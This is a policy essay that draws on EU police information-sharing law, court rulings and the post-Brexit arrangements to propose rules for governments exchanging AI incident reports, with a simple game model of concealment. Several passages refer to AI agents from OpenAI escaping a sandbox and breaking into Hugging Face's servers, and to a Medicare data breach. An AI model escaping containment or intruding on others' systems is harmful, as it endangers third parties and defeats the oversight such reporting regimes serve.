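A simple game illustrates how the chance of being caught affects sharing. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for police or AI.

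Two governments exchange reports every year. Each gains b from the other's reports and loses c by sending its own, through staff time and the risk of leaks or embarrassment. Governments care less about later gains, so they multiply a gain's value by d, a number between 0 and 1, for each year they must wait for it. If both always share, each gets b − c a year, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − d) in total.

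Now suppose that one government stops sending reports and pretends that it has nothing to tell. It still gains b but pays nothing. Each year its partner finds out with probability q and ends the exchange for good. The secret survives the year with probability 1 − q, so concealment is worth b/(1 − d(1 − q)). Sharing lasts if it is worth at least as much:

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b/(1 − d(1 − q))

Let b = 10, c = 4 and d = 0.9. Sharing is then worth 6/0.1 = 60. If the yearly chance of discovery is 5%, concealment is worth about 69, so the government conceals. If the chance is 10%, concealment is worth about 53, so the government shares. Sharing and concealment are worth the same when the chance is about 7.4%, which means a secret would last 13 or 14 years on average.

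Solving the condition for q gives the threshold directly:

q ≥ (1 − d)/d × c/(b − c)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | b | c | d | Lowest q at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 7.4% |
| Reports cost half as much | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| The partner's reports are worth twice as much | 20 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| The partner's reports are worth half as much | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 44.4% |
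| The government cares less about the future | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 16.7% |

Halving what an agency loses by sharing its reports has the same effect as doubling what it gains from its partner's, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters. If the loss is as large as the gain, no chance of being caught withholding is high enough to make sharing worthwhile.

Better detection can raise the actual chance of discovery above this threshold, which itself stays the same. It also makes governments willing to share reports when they lose more by doing so. With b = 10 and d = 0.9, a government facing a 5% chance of discovery would share its own reports only if it lost no more than about 3.1 by sharing them. At 20%, it would accept a loss of up to about 6.4.

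The punishment in this game is a permanent end to the exchange, which is harsher than anything that happened to Britain. If the partner instead suspends the exchange for five years, the threshold in the starting case rises from 7.4% to about 18%. If the suspension lasts one year, it rises to about 74%. Partners who need each other's data can't credibly threaten to stop exchanging it for ever, so they need a better chance of noticing when something is missing.

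The game also treats each government as one person who weighs the burden of reporting against the benefit. But the officer who writes the report bears much of the burden, while somebody in another department may get the benefit. Most of the reasons Disley and colleagues heard did not involve such a calculation. An officer who has never heard of the exchange won't respond to a higher q. The game leaves out honest mistakes too. A partner who ended the exchange at the first missing notice would punish a computer error as severely as a cover-up. If the exchange had more than two members, a government could learn from one partner what another had kept from it, which would raise q.

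For AI, the chance of discovery probably depends on the kind of report. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers, so no government could have kept that incident secret for long. But a near miss inside a company may have no outside witnesses, and an evaluation finding can stay hidden until somebody else tests the same model. If so, governments will find it easier to keep sharing reports of incidents that have a victim than warnings that arrive before anyone gets hurt. Independent testers in several countries would help, because a government has less to gain by hiding a finding if it knows its partner may make the same one.

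### Does trust have to come first?

James and Safjański argue that intelligence systems cannot work effectively without trust. They observe that trust develops more easily in a particular case, where people meet and see the resulting arrests, than between institutions that exchange reports for general purposes. On this view, a new exchange should begin with people who know one another, and rules alone will achieve little.

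Some of the liaison officers and board members whom Disley and colleagues interviewed opposed a stricter duty to supply Europol with information for a similar reason. Two thought it would reduce sharing because states would take it as a sign that they weren't trusted. The law at the time already imposed a mild duty, in that national units "shall" supply information, but this had little effect. Asked how committed member states were to sharing with Europol, 34% of the survey's respondents answered "to a very limited extent" and 33% "to some extent".

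The opposite view is that people come to trust an exchange by using it. One liaison officer told Disley and colleagues that his office handled about 7,000 messages a year before it started telling police at home what Europol could do. Two years later, it handled 18,000 to 19,000. New cases in Europol's message system grew by only about 31% between 2009 and 2011, so general growth probably doesn't explain the whole increase. This is one officer's account, but other liaison officers and Europol staff also saw more sharing after such campaigns.

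The drug squad that kept information to itself changed its behaviour when the liaison office arranged and hosted a meeting for one of its operations within a week. The officer said cooperation had been "completely different" since. The squad had received quick help with something it wanted, rather than being persuaded to trust Europol in general.

The states that told Saloven and colleagues that they trusted one another still reported many difficulties, above all differences in data protection law and problems with secret information. Trust was not enough, because authorities that were willing to send a file may still have lacked a lawful way to do so.

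Much of the disagreement about rules arises because the word covers both obligations to send information and restrictions on what the recipient does with it. The evidence for obligations is weak, and Disley and colleagues recommended against imposing new ones. They were more positive about restrictions, and found that Europol's data protection rules and the officer who supervised them helped to build trust with member states. An agency can send a file to people it hardly knows if it has good reason to think they will follow the restrictions. But one respondent in an earlier British study that James and Safjański cite complained that procedures got in the way, so restrictions that protect the sender still have to be quick to follow.

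Whether trust or cooperation comes first also depends on how sensitive the information is. Several liaison officers said they earned trust in small steps. One said his hosts had tested him before they confided in him, so some cooperation came before the trust. But the same officers shared sensitive cases only with people they already trusted.

It therefore seems best for governments to begin with AI incident reports that they lose little by sharing, such as the technical details of an incident that is already public, and to answer one another quickly. In the game, c would then be low and each side would soon see how large b was. Starting this way matters because the game shows only when sharing can last, not how it begins. Two governments that have never exchanged anything can go on that way indefinitely, since neither gains by sending reports to a partner that sends none.

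Routine may not be enough to get agencies to share evaluation findings. Most of the liaison officers in Neumueller's study said they had won some trust from their hosts, and many said they had won a good deal. Almost all still believed their hosts kept some things from them.

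## Which legal safeguards allow sharing, and which prevent it?

Safeguards help sharing when they limit what a recipient may do with information, because the sender keeps some control after sending it. They hinder sharing when they give the holder a broad reason to withhold it. Nobody has measured how much each safeguard changes what states share, so this judgement rests on the wording of the laws, what officers told researchers and how a few disputes turned out.

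### Limits on what the recipient may do

#### Handling codes and originator control

Suppose that in the Lyon robbery the French police got the suspect's name from an informant in the gang. If they send it to Spain over SIENA, they can attach one of Europol's handling codes:

- **H1:** the recipient may not use the information as evidence in court without the sender's permission.
- **H2:** the recipient may not pass it on without the sender's permission.
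- **H3:** some other restriction applies, which the sender writes out.

The codes put originator control into practice. Under the Europol Regulation, as amended (European Union, 2022), whoever supplies information decides what Europol may use it for. The supplier can also restrict who sees it and where it goes, and set when Europol must erase it. Directive 2023/977 has a similar rule for exchanges between states, so Spain needs France's consent before it answers an Italian request with information that came from France.

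This reassures an officer who has an informant to protect. But Europol may have information a state needs and be unable to share it, because it must first ask the supplier and get explicit agreement. The problem grows when analysts combine material. If a report draws on five states and each would independently consent 90% of the time (an invented figure), all five would consent only 59% of the time.

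Europol must override the restrictions in one case, when warning the state concerned is absolutely necessary to prevent an imminent threat to life. It must tell the supplier at the same time and justify the decision. An exchange of AI incident reports would need a similar exception for when agents are attacking a hospital and the originator's office is closed.

Police information carries a second label, which rates its reliability. A letter grades the source from A (not in doubt) to C (mostly unreliable), with X for a source that nobody can assess. A number grades the information from 1 (certainly accurate) to 4 (second-hand and impossible to corroborate). Europol can't change a state's rating without that state's agreement. Rating a report this way takes the sender a few seconds, and it would suit early AI incident reports. In July 2026, Hugging Face could have given a high rating to its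 own logs and a low one to any guess about which model was responsible.

#### Purpose limitation

For each analysis project, Europol has to define the purpose, whose data the project may contain, who takes part and how long the data stay there. Staff may use the data in another project only if that is necessary, proportionate and compatible with the other project's terms. This reassures the people in the files and the states that sent the data for one investigation. But an analyst working on drugs may miss a link to the jewel thieves, or may have to write a justification before looking for one.

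The European Union's Directive 2023/977 treats sharing information for an investigation separately from using it as evidence in court. If French police request information from Spain, for example, they can use the answer as evidence only if Spain consents. They can therefore get the answer within days and argue later about using it at trial. AI regulators have most reason to copy this part of the police rules, because companies fear that a candid report will be used in court.

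#### Passenger records and case C-817/19

The most important recent ruling on limiting the purposes for which data may be used concerns passenger name records. EU law requires airlines to send national police units the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. The units check the data against databases and profiles of suspicious travel. Belgium also collected data on journeys within the EU and let its intelligence services use the data. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

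On 21 June 2022 the Court upheld the EU directive, but only on a narrow reading:

- States may use the data only against terrorism and against serious crime with an objective link to air travel.
- They may cover all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise they have to pick particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
- They may keep every passenger's data for six months. After that, they may keep only the data of passengers whom objective evidence connects with a risk.
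- Except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority must approve later requests for a passenger's data.
- Software that changes its own criteria without human review may not select passengers.

The Court had reason to worry about accuracy. In 2018 and 2019, officers reviewing the people flagged by the automatic checks found that at least five out of six were false matches.

The ruling left states with less data to share, and police can no longer search old bookings for someone who only later became a suspect. But it did not strike down the system, and a state that sends the remaining data abroad has less reason to fear that a court will find the exchange unlawful. A regulator that collected AI logs to understand a failure and then searched them for crimes by ordinary users could invite a similar legal challenge.

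### When may a state refuse to answer?

Directive 2023/977 lists the only grounds on which a state may refuse a request. eucrim's *Exchange of Information between Law Enforcement Authorities on New Footing* explains that refusal is meant to be the exception. The right-hand column below is an inference about what each ground might look like for AI incident reports.

| A state may refuse if | Possible AI equivalent |
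|---|---|
| Its police don't have the information | The company never filed a report |
| The request lacks required details, such as its purpose | The same |
| A judge refuses to authorise the release | A court has sealed the company's records |
| The request is for personal data outside the permitted categories | Users' conversations appear in the logs |
| The information is inaccurate or out of date | A later investigation has contradicted the first report |
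| Release would harm essential national security interests | The finding describes a new way to attack computers |
| Release would endanger an investigation or a person | Prosecutors are investigating the developer |
| Release would unduly harm a company's important interests | The report contains trade secrets |
| The matter is a minor offence, or no offence, under its own law | The event falls below its reporting threshold |
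| Another country supplied the information and has not consented | The finding comes from an ally's test |

These grounds for refusal reassure governments that a duty to answer won't force them to expose an agent or ruin a trial. Without that reassurance, governments would probably not have accepted the duty. The Directive also limits refusals. A state can withhold only the part of the information that causes the problem and must send the rest. It must give its reasons within the same deadline as an answer. If a request is unclear, the state should ask for clarification before refusing, and the time it spends waiting doesn't count toward the deadline.

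The three grounds about harm are the easiest to apply too broadly. The Directive requires "objective reasons", but the requesting state can't see the file, so it can't easily tell whether the harm is real. The ground about minor matters could also block a lot of sharing about AI incidents. Under a similar rule, California could have declined to discuss the Hugging Face breach with France, because its officials had decided that the breach didn't meet California's threshold.

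The duty to volunteer information is weaker still. It lapses if a judge has refused authorisation or one of the three harm grounds applies. Because there was no request, no one receives a refusal or the reasons for it. A government that relied on the same exceptions to withhold information about an AI near miss would never have to explain why.

### Logs, corrections and deletion

An access log records who viewed or changed an entry and when. Europol must keep logs that nobody can alter, and a national unit can obtain them for an investigation into a data protection breach. If the informant's name leaked, the French could find out who had viewed it. Logs require storage and staff to check them, but they don't stop anyone with a good reason from using the data. States and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote a common plan for inspecting the logs of SIS searches, and inspectors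 have used it at Europol, according to the EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026).

Logs help only if staff use the systems that keep them. Biometric Update's *Europol operated ‘shadow’ IT systems without data safeguards* describes an investigation into a platform that Europol's cybercrime unit ran alongside the official databases. The platform held identity documents and data on people not suspected of a crime, and it did not record who viewed or changed them. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data* reports a demand that the EDPS ban such systems. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that the EDPS opened a new investigation in November 2026 into how Europol handles sensitive personal data.

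The right to correction protects people whom the police have confused with someone else. A person can ask what data Europol holds about them, either directly or through the authority in any member state. The national authority has a month to forward the request, and Europol then has three months to answer. If the data are wrong, recipients must be told of the correction at once and must correct their own copies.

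The right to ask Europol what data it holds about you has a large gap. The state that supplied the data can object to Europol's proposed answer, and Europol must take "the utmost account" of the objection. To protect an investigation, Europol may say only that it has carried out the checks, without revealing whether it holds any data about the person. This is hard to avoid if gang members can also make requests, but it means that innocent people can get the same uninformative reply.

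For AI incident reports, the duty to tell every recipient about a correction matters more than the right to ask. That duty would deal with foreign governments keeping a first report that later findings have contradicted. A developer should probably also have the right to challenge a report about its model, but not to delay it.

Europol must review at least every three years whether it still needs a person's data. Without a decision to keep the data, it is deleted automatically. If the state that supplied the data erases its copy, Europol must erase the data too, unless it has fuller information than the state has that justifies keeping it. The offices that exchange messages under the Directive must review the data they hold for the first time within six months after an exchange ends.

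Deletion limits the harm from leaks and old mistakes, but it also destroys information that may become useful later. For example, the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 looked much more important in July. The police deletion rule therefore seems a poor model for most of an AI report. A government could delete the users' data after a few months and keep the technical description, which harms nobody's privacy.

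### The order to delete Europol's data

The European Data Protection Supervisor can demand access to everything Europol holds, enter its offices, ban particular uses of data and order data to be deleted. Since 2022 it has also been able to fine Europol for ignoring certain orders. This supervision reassures people who can't look inside the agency, including officials of the states that supply it with data. It also takes up staff time and can halt useful work. A long dispute about deletion shows how governments react when that happens.

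National police forces sent Europol datasets so large that it couldn't immediately tell which people in them were connected to crime. Europol may process data only on certain groups, such as suspects, victims and witnesses, but it kept unsorted datasets anyway, sometimes for years. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opened an inquiry in April 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol moved the data to a separate, more secure environment but did not set a suitable deadline for sorting them.

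On 3 January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave Europol six months from receiving a dataset to sort it, and ordered it to erase whatever was left unsorted. Europol had 12 months for datasets it already held. The EDPS (2022) argued that people could otherwise be wrongly linked to crime anywhere in the EU, which could damage their careers and private lives.

Europol objected that the order would limit its ability to analyse large datasets for national police. IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) reports that Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge". Their concern was reasonable, since the EDPS itself said that sorting the data often took years. But Europol had had almost three years since the inquiry began to propose a limit it could accept.

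The European Parliament and the Council settled the matter by changing the law. Europol now has 18 months to sort a dataset, and up to three years in justified cases. The period starts when Europol establishes that the data fall within its objectives, not when the data arrive. The amendment also let states retroactively authorise Europol to keep processing older datasets, according to eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation*. The amendment took effect on 28 June 2022, six days before the first new data would have reached the EDPS's six-month limit.

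The EDPS sued, arguing that the change legalised what the EDPS had forbidden and undermined its independence. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the legislature had changed the rules the EDPS supervises but not the EDPS's powers, so the change did not directly concern the EDPS (Court of Justice of the EU, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)*, 2023). The EDPS appealed. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the higher court, took its side in May 2025 (Riehle, *AG*, 2025), but the judges rejected the appeal in November 2026.

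After the judgment, the EDPS can still inspect Europol and order it to delete data. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the judgment makes the EDPS meaningless. But Alexandersson, a Swedish campaigner, also rightly notes that the Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful, so nobody has yet answered the EDPS's main objection.

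The amendment favoured sharing. States kept their say over the datasets they had supplied, but the people in those datasets lost an early deadline for deleting their data. The same could happen with logs that a developer gives to a regulator. Even if the regulator promises to delete them after six months, a legislature can extend the period before then, and the supervisor may be unable to challenge the extension in court. Developers will probably rely more on redacting logs before they send them than on such promises.

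The argument continues over the Commission's 2026 proposal for a new Europol law. Statewatch warns of unprecedented access to personal data in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). According to Eunews, the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits on what data can be used for and how long it can be kept.

### What auditors found inside SIS

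A promise to protect information also depends on the security of the place that holds it. EDPS auditors spent two days at eu-LISA's site in Strasbourg in December 2023 and finished their report on SIS in September 2024. The EDPS's public summary, *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* (2025), praises eu-LISA's cooperation and asks for progress reports every three months, but describes no flaws.

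Journalists at Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports obtained the full report. Besides the thousands of severe flaws and the slow repairs, it criticised how many people had access to the system. According to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*, an "excessive number" of accounts had administrator rights. Another 69 people who did not work directly for the EU had access without the necessary security clearance. Workers at Sopra Steria, the contractor, had suggested charging €19,000 extra to fix some of the flaws. eu-LISA replied that its maintenance fee of more than €500,000 a month already covered this work. Sopra Steria told the auditors that it had met its legal and contractual obligations.

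eu-LISA had also failed to tell its management board about the security gaps, Agence Europe reported. The member states sit on that board. The governments whose data were at risk were therefore not getting the warnings they needed to decide what to put in the system.

The Commission said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen SIS data, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025). However, an insider with administrator rights may be able to hide a theft.

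A central store of AI reports would hold far fewer records than SIS, but one evaluation finding could be more useful to an attacker than thousands of records of stolen number plates. If AI agents can already break out of a sandbox and into another company's servers, a database that explains how they did it is an obvious target. Governments could reasonably refuse to put their most sensitive findings in the store until they had seen an audit of it, including the parts not made public.

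### Sending data outside the EU

Europol can send information that isn't personal data to foreign authorities fairly freely, if the supplier has not restricted it. For personal data it needs one of these:

- a Commission decision that the country protects personal data adequately
- an agreement between the EU and that country with suitable safeguards
- a cooperation agreement that Europol itself signed before May 2017
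- its management board's authorisation, based on safeguards in a binding document or on Europol's own assessment
- a decision by its executive director in a particular case, for instance to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security.

The last of these doesn't permit mass or routine transfers. With the EDPS's agreement, the board can also approve a set of transfers for up to a year at a time. The recipient must promise to use the data only for the agreed purpose. A member state that supplied the data must consent to the transfer and can withdraw consent at any time.

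These conditions reassure people whose data might otherwise go to police in a country with no privacy law, as well as states that would be blamed if it did. They also cause delays, since an international agreement can take years to negotiate. But AI incident reports could avoid most of this delay, because a description of how a model escaped from its sandbox doesn't have to name anyone. If governments sent that description separately from the logs, the strictest of the police conditions would not apply to it.

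### The dispute over Prüm II

Before the final vote, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, asked the European Parliament to reject Prüm II. In *Automated data exchange in Prüm II* (2024), EDRi objected that the law had too few safeguards for fundamental rights and could encourage more states to adopt facial recognition. It saw the law as part of an EU trend of putting security above human rights.

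The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/982 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as Prüm II, does not answer EDRi directly, but its preamble makes the case for the law. It stresses that a person has to decide whether to launch a search, confirm a match, ask for the personal details and release them. States must assess the risks to data protection before they connect a database. The preamble also cites the one-year sentence threshold for face searches, the coded index of police records and minimum quality standards for biometric data.

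This is a good answer to the fear that computers will send people's details across Europe without anyone checking, but a weaker answer to concerns about facial recognition. The one-year threshold is low (ordinary theft carries up to five years in Germany), and a duty to make facial images searchable gives states a reason to organise them for searching. EDRi's prediction can be tested only after states have connected their images.

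Having a person decide whether to release a name slows the system, but it probably also made the system acceptable to states, because they keep control over the release. Civil liberties groups and interior ministries both wanted this step, though for different reasons.

### What needs protecting in an AI report?

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern, since a full account of the Hugging Face breach might reveal how OpenAI trains its agents and arranges its security. The Directive's exception for companies is a fair model because it covers only "undue" harm and only the affected part of the information. Under a similar rule, a government could withhold the training method and still describe the failure. The government would have to decide for itself what to withhold, because a developer has a strong incentive to mark the whole report as secret.

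Legal privilege keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. If a company asks its lawyers to investigate an incident, its frankest account may therefore be privileged. Giving that document to a regulator can destroy the protection. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let a party disclose privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from private opponents. Companies will probably send a separate factual report instead, which should be enough for most foreign readers.

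Classified findings are harder to share. Prüm II avoids the problem by carrying only unclassified information. Governments sharing AI incident reports can't do that so easily, because an evaluation finding about cyberattacks may be classified from the start. A foreign regulator may need security clearances and a secure room to read a report that an intelligence agency has classified. A short unclassified warning, written at the same time as the full finding, would reach more people.

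Some details, such as the flaw through which the agents left OpenAI's sandbox, would help an attacker no matter who holds them. These need protection only until the vendor has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the update. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets a national cybersecurity team delay passing on a vulnerability report, but only in exceptional cases and for as long as strictly necessary. A temporary restriction like this is better than a permanent one, which keeps the information from people who need to learn from it.

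AI agents' logs can contain passwords, private messages and, in a case like Medicare's, possibly health data. Privacy law is a good reason for governments not to send raw logs abroad, but it doesn't justify withholding the whole report.

#### What the AI Act keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and audits, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules do not affect their duties to exchange information and issue warnings within the EU.

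This is a fairly strong promise to companies. California makes a similar promise by exempting incident reports from its public records law. Both rules make it easier for a developer to be candid with its regulator.

These safeguards help less with sharing abroad. Even with a confidentiality agreement, the AI Act provides for exchange only with another country's "regulatory authorities". The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate anyone, so it is unclear whether it qualifies. If it doesn't, the rule excludes one of the bodies that would understand a report best. The Act also has no general system of handling codes. For some sensitive information about AI that police and border authorities use, an authority must consult the originator before disclosing it but does not need the originator's consent. A foreign government used to originator control may find that too weak.

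### Should companies that report early get protection?

The case for protection is that punishment makes companies hide things. Suppose a company has broken a rule and would pay a fine F if the authorities found out. If it reports the matter itself, it gets a discount s and pays (1 − s)F. If it hides the matter, the authorities discover it with probability p, and it then pays F plus an extra penalty P for hiding it. Reporting costs no more than hiding if:

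(1 − s)F ≤ p(F + P)

Suppose F is €100 million and P is €50 million, both invented figures. If the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding an incident costs €75 million on average, so a 25% discount is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, hiding costs €15 million on average, and the discount has to be 85%. A small discount may therefore be enough for an incident with a victim who will complain anyway, while a near miss inside a company needs almost complete protection or a much larger penalty for hiding it.

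Other fields already offer some protection to those who report incidents. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, notifying an incident must not by itself increase a company's liability. In Germany, authorities can use a company's data breach notice to fine it only if the company agrees. EU aviation law goes further. States must not prosecute unintended violations they know about only through a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious negligence.

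Under the AI Act, a national authority that fines the maker of a high-risk system must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. The Act does not list this factor for fines on developers of general-purpose models, the companies that matter most here. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report violations, such as an engineer who goes to the authorities, but this does not protect their employer.

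There are good arguments against going much further. A company could report a scandal the day before a newspaper published it and escape a fine it deserved. Victims need evidence, and the company's report may be the best they can get. Regulators also need some threat of punishment, or companies will report the minimum. One reason for OpenAI to answer the AI Office's follow-up questions is that the Office can fine it.

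The best compromise seems to be to stop prosecutors from using the report itself against the company, but let them prosecute the conduct with evidence that investigators find independently. Companies that hid evidence, acted deliberately or reported only when discovery was certain would get no protection. Reporting would still carry some risk, because investigators could use the report to work out where to look.

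Sharing a report abroad increases the company's legal risk, because a promise from the AI Office does not bind a prosecutor in Texas, and each new recipient adds a country in which the company could face a case. Police solved a similar problem with the H1 code and the Directive's rule that the sender decides whether information may be used in court. If foreign recipients accepted the same limit, a regulator could pass on a report without breaking its promise to the company that wrote it. Otherwise, domestic protection for companies that report could reduce sharing, because the regulator would have to withhold their reports from other countries to keep its promise.

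### Which safeguards raise sharing?

The safeguards most likely to increase sharing apply after the information has been sent. Limits on its use in court, access logs and a duty to pass on corrections all let a cautious sender agree to share. These safeguards work only if the recipient obeys them, so independent supervision matters to governments as well as to citizens, as Disley and colleagues found at Europol.

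The exceptions for national security and companies' interests apply before any information is shared, and an official who would rather not share is most likely to use them as an excuse. Abolishing them isn't realistic, but they would be harder to abuse if officials had to send the harmless part of a report and explain why they withheld the rest, both by a deadline.

Originator control both allows and prevents sharing. A state is more willing to share information when it can decide who else receives it, but it can then keep that information from everyone else. This control works best for sensitive findings that few people need, and worst for warnings that many countries need quickly. For a warning, the originator could consent in advance to further sharing.

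Directive 2023/977 requires member states to send the Commission data each year on how their police exchange information. If those data include how often states refuse to share information and on what grounds, they could soon show whether states cite national security and company interests rarely or routinely.

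## How far does the comparison with police hold?

The police evidence is useful for understanding how governments pass information to one another, but less so for how they get it in the first place, because police forces collect most of their own information while AI regulators depend on what companies tell them. The comparison is also weak for evaluation findings that reveal a potential weapon, because police files seldom contain anything similar. The EU's shared court, budget and inspections weaken the comparison less than they might seem to, since Britain has left them and still exchanges a lot of police data.

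### Companies write the reports about themselves

In the Lyon robbery, the French police decide what goes into the suspect's file, and he has no say in it. With an AI incident, the company whose product is involved usually writes the first version of the report. An AI regulator may have little information to send even if it is willing to share, whereas European police forces had plenty and were slow to share it.

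Other industries have had this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In one example from the paper, the US road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that there were defects or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled cars over the same problem the regulator had raised.

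Some state laws on data breaches, for example, exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Lessons from police data exchange therefore apply only once a regulator has obtained a decent report, and regulators can learn little from police about how to obtain one.

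Countries without frontier developers could still contribute information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Victims of AI incidents could likewise add to developers' accounts, as Hugging Face did with its logs.

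AI reports are also mainly about systems, unlike police files, so most of the rules that protect people under suspicion matter less. Governments should probably share the information differently too, relying more on warnings than on searches. Police search for the state that has information about a suspect because he can be in only one country at a time, whereas a flaw in a model matters wherever the model runs.

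### What aviation does about a few large manufacturers

Most of the important facts about frontier AI come from a few developers in the United States and China. Aviation, which Singapore has cited as a model, is closer to this than policing is, because Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed and built the plane can send representatives, who bring the manufacturer's knowledge. No treaty gave Australia a similar way to get OpenAI's logs after the Medicare breach.

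Even so, the manufacturer's home government can know much more than everyone else. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. It let the planes keep flying, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The estimate became public only in December 2019. Governments that rely on American reports about American AI models could be left uninformed in the same way, so they have reason to want their own test results.

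Aviation is also unusually good at collecting reports of near misses. Since 1975, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use them to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

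American railways got a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some left because they thought it didn't work. The same rules and operator were therefore not enough to secure wide participation. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The aviation regulator also runs some of its reporting programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

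If NASA's role explains some of the success, governments should let bodies that can't impose fines receive AI incident reports from other countries. The AI Act makes this harder because it lets confidential information be exchanged outside the EU only with regulatory authorities.

### Britain after Brexit

Most governments that exchanged AI incident reports would have no common court to settle disputes, no common budget to pay for software and no inspectors with a right to visit. Britain's police have exchanged data with the EU on roughly those terms since the end of 2020.

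The EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement provides the legal basis, but Britain still had to pass the usual Prüm evaluation to carry on. Experts from Germany, Austria and France led the evaluation, which the Council of the European Union approved in June 2022. Britain also has to tell a joint committee which offices handle requests and how many fingerprint searches it can process, according to the Council.

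The Commission can no longer take Britain to court for neglecting the exchange, but each side can instead threaten to leave. The House of Lords' *Lords Committee finds that post-Brexit UK-EU security cooperation is sub-optimal* (2023) explains that either side can end the whole agreement with 12 months' notice. The part on policing could end at once if Britain left the European Convention on Human Rights or changed its data protection law.

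#### What Britain kept

Britain has kept exchanging police data with EU countries since it left the EU, despite its earlier breaches of trust. In February 2026 it listed 24 partners for DNA, more than the EU members Denmark (16), Ireland (13) and Italy (9). The true number may be 25, because Slovenia lists Britain as a partner but isn't on Britain's list. For fingerprints Britain had 13 partners, fewer than most EU members. The Lords committee heard in 2023 that Prüm exchange was still broadly effective, that work with Europol was mostly smooth, and that leaving the EU had not harmed the exchange of criminal records.

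The UK Parliament's *Brexit*, a 2018 report on the planned UK-EU security treaty, noted that EU states had never exchanged criminal records with an outside country through an EU system. The two sides agreed to do so anyway two years later.

Britain already had authorisation to exchange DNA data when it left the EU, so its case shows only that an exchange can outlast shared institutions, which is easier than starting one without them. Norway belongs to Schengen but not to the EU, and EU states have been allowed to exchange Prüm data with it since January 2024. Two years later, it exchanged fingerprints only with Austria, and DNA with three countries at most. One slow country doesn't prove that outsiders struggle to start, but governments planning to exchange AI incident reports would, like Norway, be starting a new exchange rather than continuing an existing one.

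#### What the loss of SIS cost

Britain lost access to SIS, which its police had consulted 603 million times in 2019. Many of those checks were probably automatic, so the slower service since the loss is better evidence of harm than the number of checks. British police now rely on Interpol, the worldwide police organisation. Interpol takes hours to supply information, while SIS took seconds, according to Professional Security's *Interpol database no substitute for Schengen*, and an officer who has stopped a car can't wait that long.

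British police see an EU country's alert only if that country also enters it in Interpol's system. Police forces tend to skip this extra work, which benefits foreign police.

In its defence, the Home Office said Britain had been a safe country before it joined SIS in 2015. Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, quotes the department as saying that officers could still see Interpol's notices at the border and search 90 million records of suspect documents. This doesn't address the complaint about speed, but the critics haven't shown how many criminals got away because of the change.

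A replacement has been slow to arrive. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that Britain's planned alert platform would need an agreement with its partners and would not be ready before the 2027–28 financial year. In the House of Lords' *International Law Enforcement Alerts Platform Debate* (2024), a new government said it wanted a security agreement with the EU covering real-time intelligence. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), issued after a summit in November, says the existing trade agreement "functions effectively" despite certain barriers.

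Even a perfect match can be less useful to a country outside the EU. Thirteen EU states stopped extraditing their own citizens to Britain, which prevents a trial there in dozens of cases a year, according to the House of Lords. So British police may learn from a Prüm search whose blood they have found and still be unable to bring that person to trial in Britain.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept access to the systems in which a state answers a specific question, but lost access to SIS, the list that members share. The only non-EU countries that had ever joined SIS were associated with Schengen, so precedent counted against Britain. If governments treat AI reports the same way, countries outside a core group will be able to get answers to specific questions long before they can use a common database.

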